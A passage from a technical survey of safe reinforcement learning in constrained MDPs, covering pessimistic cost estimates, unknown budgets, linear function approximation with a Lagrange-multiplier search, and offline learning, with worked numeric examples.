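| S-OPS, original bound | 2.3 million | 15.3 million |
| S-OPS, improved bound | 382,000 | 1.5 million |

No policy can lose more than 6 million here, so the original bound is uninformative for the smaller slack. The improved leading term is the same as DOPE's, although DOPE assumes fixed rewards. The best known leading term for changing rewards is therefore worse than the one for fixed rewards only by the factor of $\sqrt H$ that DOPE+ saves through its total-variance argument.

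Stradi and colleagues also consider weaker safety assumptions. Their SV-OPS runs the candidate without mixing in a baseline, and its regret and strong violation are both of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, like OptCMDP's. CV-OPS first learns a safe policy and then runs S-OPS with it. The bound on its search length grows with the inverse fourth power of the largest slack, so halving that slack multiplies the bound by 16. For CSTRL-US, which uses a similar search, the factor is 4.

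### A budget the agent has to estimate

The budget may be unknown. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the examples of a car on unfamiliar roads and dose limits for a new drug. In their model, the agent receives random readings of the budget as it acts.

In principle, the pessimistic method needs only one more confidence interval, for the budget. If $\hat C$ is the estimated budget and $t$ is the interval's radius, the agent plans with $\hat C-t$. Under the good event this is at most the true budget, so a policy whose pessimistic cost is at most $\hat C-t$ is safe. Suppose the first robot has 100 readings of its budget, each between 0 and 1, that average 0.2. With a radius of 0.136, it plans with a budget of 0.064 and may go fast with probability 0.13 instead of 0.42. The designer would also have to know that the baseline is safe without knowing the budget.

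SPOT, Zuo and He's algorithm, uses this cautious limit but does not guarantee safety in every episode. It uses optimistic estimates of the constraint values and enforces the limit through a multiplier. Its regret and cumulative violation are both of order $\sqrt K$, and episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it in the cumulative violation.

Zuo and He compare this version with one that uses an optimistic limit, and conclude that the cautious limit gives less violation but more regret. Their bounds support the claim about regret more clearly than the claim about violation. The cautious version's regret bound has an extra factor of up to $\sqrt{SA}$, but with a single constraint the two violation bounds have the same order, apart from factors that depend on the slack.

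SPOT can also estimate the limit from only recent episodes, such as the latest half, to respond faster when conditions change. However, the confidence interval assumes a fixed expected value and has no term for drift, so the estimate may still be too high if the true limit has recently fallen.

### Too many states to count

If a state includes a camera image or several continuous measurements, the agent may never see the same state twice. Its visit counts then stay at 0 or 1, and its confidence intervals never narrow. The agent can then learn only if data from one state also apply to others.

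Kitamura and colleagues assume a linear CMDP. A known function $\phi$ describes every state-action pair by $d$ numbers, called features, and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

The agent does not know $\mu_h$. But for any table of future values, the expected value after an action is also linear in the $d$ features, so the agent can estimate it by regression from past transitions. The uncertainty of the estimate is proportional to

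$$\beta_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=I_d+\sum_{i<k}\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)\,\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)^\top,$$

where $I_d$ is the identity matrix and the sum runs over earlier episodes. Visit counts are a special case. If every pair has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, then $\beta$ equals $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ visits.

With shared features, the agent can assess pairs that it has never visited. Suppose a courier has made 100 trips on paved roads, with features $(1,0)$, and 25 on gravel, with features $(0,1)$. The uncertainty is 0.100 for paved roads and 0.196 for gravel. A new road that is half paved and half gravel has features $(0.5,0.5)$ and an uncertainty of

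$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{101}+\frac{0.25}{26}}=0.110.$$

The courier can therefore plan for this road before its first trip on it, but the estimate is only as accurate as the linear assumption. If the change of surface is itself dangerous, the features don't capture that danger and the interval is too narrow.

### Choosing a policy without a linear program

The pessimistic constraint, the safe baseline and the mixture argument still work with features, but the linear program does not, because its size grows with the number of states. The Lagrangian method of the earlier algorithms also has difficulty, because the agent has to truncate impossible values at each step, and truncated values are no longer linear in an occupancy measure.

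OPSE-LCMDP, the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues, searches over a single number instead. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, it works backwards from the last step and gives each action the score

$$q_h(s,a)=\text{optimistic reward}+\text{exploration bonus}-\lambda\times\text{pessimistic cost}.$$

Each term includes the future steps of the episode. The bonus compensates for the pessimistic constraint and contains the factor $H/D$. The policy then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{q_h(s,a)/\kappa}$, so a smaller $\kappa$ favours the highest-scoring action more strongly. The regression needs future values only at states that followed earlier visits, so the agent never has to list all states.

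Before each episode, the agent chooses $\lambda$ as follows.

1. It tests the policy for a very large $\lambda$. If even this policy's pessimistic cost exceeds the budget, it runs the baseline.
2. It tests the policy for $\lambda=0$ and runs it if its pessimistic cost is within the budget.
3. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the interval between a value that fails and one that passes. After a number of halvings of order $H$, it runs the policy for the value that passes.

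The first robot illustrates the search. Going fast earns 0.8 more than going slow and has a pessimistic cost of 0.476. The example uses $\kappa = 0.1$ and leaves out the bonus. The search starts with the interval from 0, which fails, to 4, which passes.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of going fast | Pessimistic cost | Within the budget of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.085 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.458 | No |
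| 1.5 | 0.703 | 0.334 | No |
| 1.75 | 0.418 | 0.199 | Yes |

After four tests, the robot is close to the highest permitted probability of 0.42. If it always took the action with the highest score, it would again jump between always fast and always slow.

Every policy the agent runs either has passed the pessimistic test or is the baseline, so safety does not depend on how well the search works, although the regret bound does. A larger $\lambda$ always makes the policy safer when values are exact, but may not when they are estimated. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the policy for a sufficiently large $\lambda$ still passes the test once the agent has enough data about the baseline. The agent runs the baseline in at most about $d^3H^4/D^2$ episodes, multiplied by a logarithm of $K$.

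The leading term of the regret is $H^4\sqrt{d^5K}/D$, which does not depend on the number of states. However, the bound is much looser for small problems. If the three-state problem has a separate feature for each of its six state-action pairs, the formula gives 48 million after a million episodes, far above the maximum possible loss of 6 million. The method is worthwhile when a few features describe a very large number of states.

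Kitamura and colleagues present this as the first method for linear CMDPs with zero violation in every episode and sublinear regret. An earlier algorithm had a smaller regret bound of order $H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$, but it allowed violations of order $\sqrt K$ and needed computation of order $K^H$, which is $10^{18}$ for a thousand episodes of six steps. In simulations on several linear CMDPs, the earlier algorithm violated the constraints, while the new method and DOPE did not. DOPE works only when there are few states.

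The results cover a single budget and a fixed starting state. With several budgets, $\lambda$ becomes a list of numbers, and searching for it by halving an interval no longer works. The analysis also assumes known rewards and costs, although Kitamura and colleagues consider the extension to unknown ones straightforward.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A designer may have records from an existing system but no permission to experiment. The agent then computes one policy from the data and cannot correct it later. The pessimistic cost estimate still works, because its safety proof does not depend on collecting more data. The reward bonus no longer serves a purpose, because the agent will not learn from the actions that the bonus favours.

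The courier robot has records of 1,000 fast trips on gravel and only 5 on the paved road. With only this data, its pessimistic plan earns 0.226 per episode. The bonus that led the learning robot to a better policy would leave this robot permanently with a policy that earns only 0.2.

If the rewards are uncertain too, the agent should underestimate them. Otherwise it may choose an action because of one lucky observation. The pessimistic reward is

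$$\underline r_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)-b_h(s,a)-U_h(s,a),$$

with the same corrections as for cost. The agent solves the ordinary linear program in the estimated model $\hat P$, with $\underline r$ as the reward and $\bar c$ as the cost.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the resulting policy and $\pi$ any other policy that passes the pessimistic cost test. Under the good event,

$$V_r^{\hat\pi}\;\ge\;V_{\underline r}^{\hat\pi}(\hat P)\;\ge\;V_{\underline r}^{\pi}(\hat P)\;\ge\;V_r^{\pi}-W^{\pi},\qquad W^{\pi}=\mathbb E^{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}2\,(b_h+U_h)(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

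The first inequality holds because $\underline r$ underestimates the reward of every policy, and the second because $\hat\pi$ is the best choice under $\underline r$. The last follows from the value difference lemma. The loss relative to $\pi$ is therefore at most $W^\pi$, which depends only on how well the data cover the states and actions that $\pi$ visits, so the bound holds even if the dataset contains nothing about other actions.

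This is why the data have to cover a good safe policy. If the 1,000 fast trips had been on the paved road, with the same damage rate, the courier's pessimistic plan would earn 0.451, close to the optimum of 0.5.

The best safe policy usually fails the pessimistic test, so the comparison again uses a mixture of it and a policy with slack $D$. If the data cover the second policy well enough for its $W$ to be at most $D/2$, mixing adds at most $2HW^{\pi^*}/D$ to the loss. The agent does not have to know which policy this is, because the linear program optimizes over all policies. Pessimism about cost thus introduces the ratio $H/D$ without exploration too.

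Safe-DPVI (2021) is doubly pessimistic because it builds a conservative set of safe policies and then selects from that set using a conservative estimate of reward. PEDI (2021) combines pessimistic estimates with a multiplier on the constraint. Its guarantee bounds the lost reward and the constraint violation, but the policy it returns may still exceed the budget by an amount that depends on the data.

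If there is too little data, there may be no policy that passes the pessimistic test. An agent that can run new episodes would run its baseline until the confidence intervals narrowed, but an agent with a fixed dataset can only return the baseline, if it has one. An agent that has a dataset and can also run new episodes may be able to get a baseline from the data, as StepMix does.
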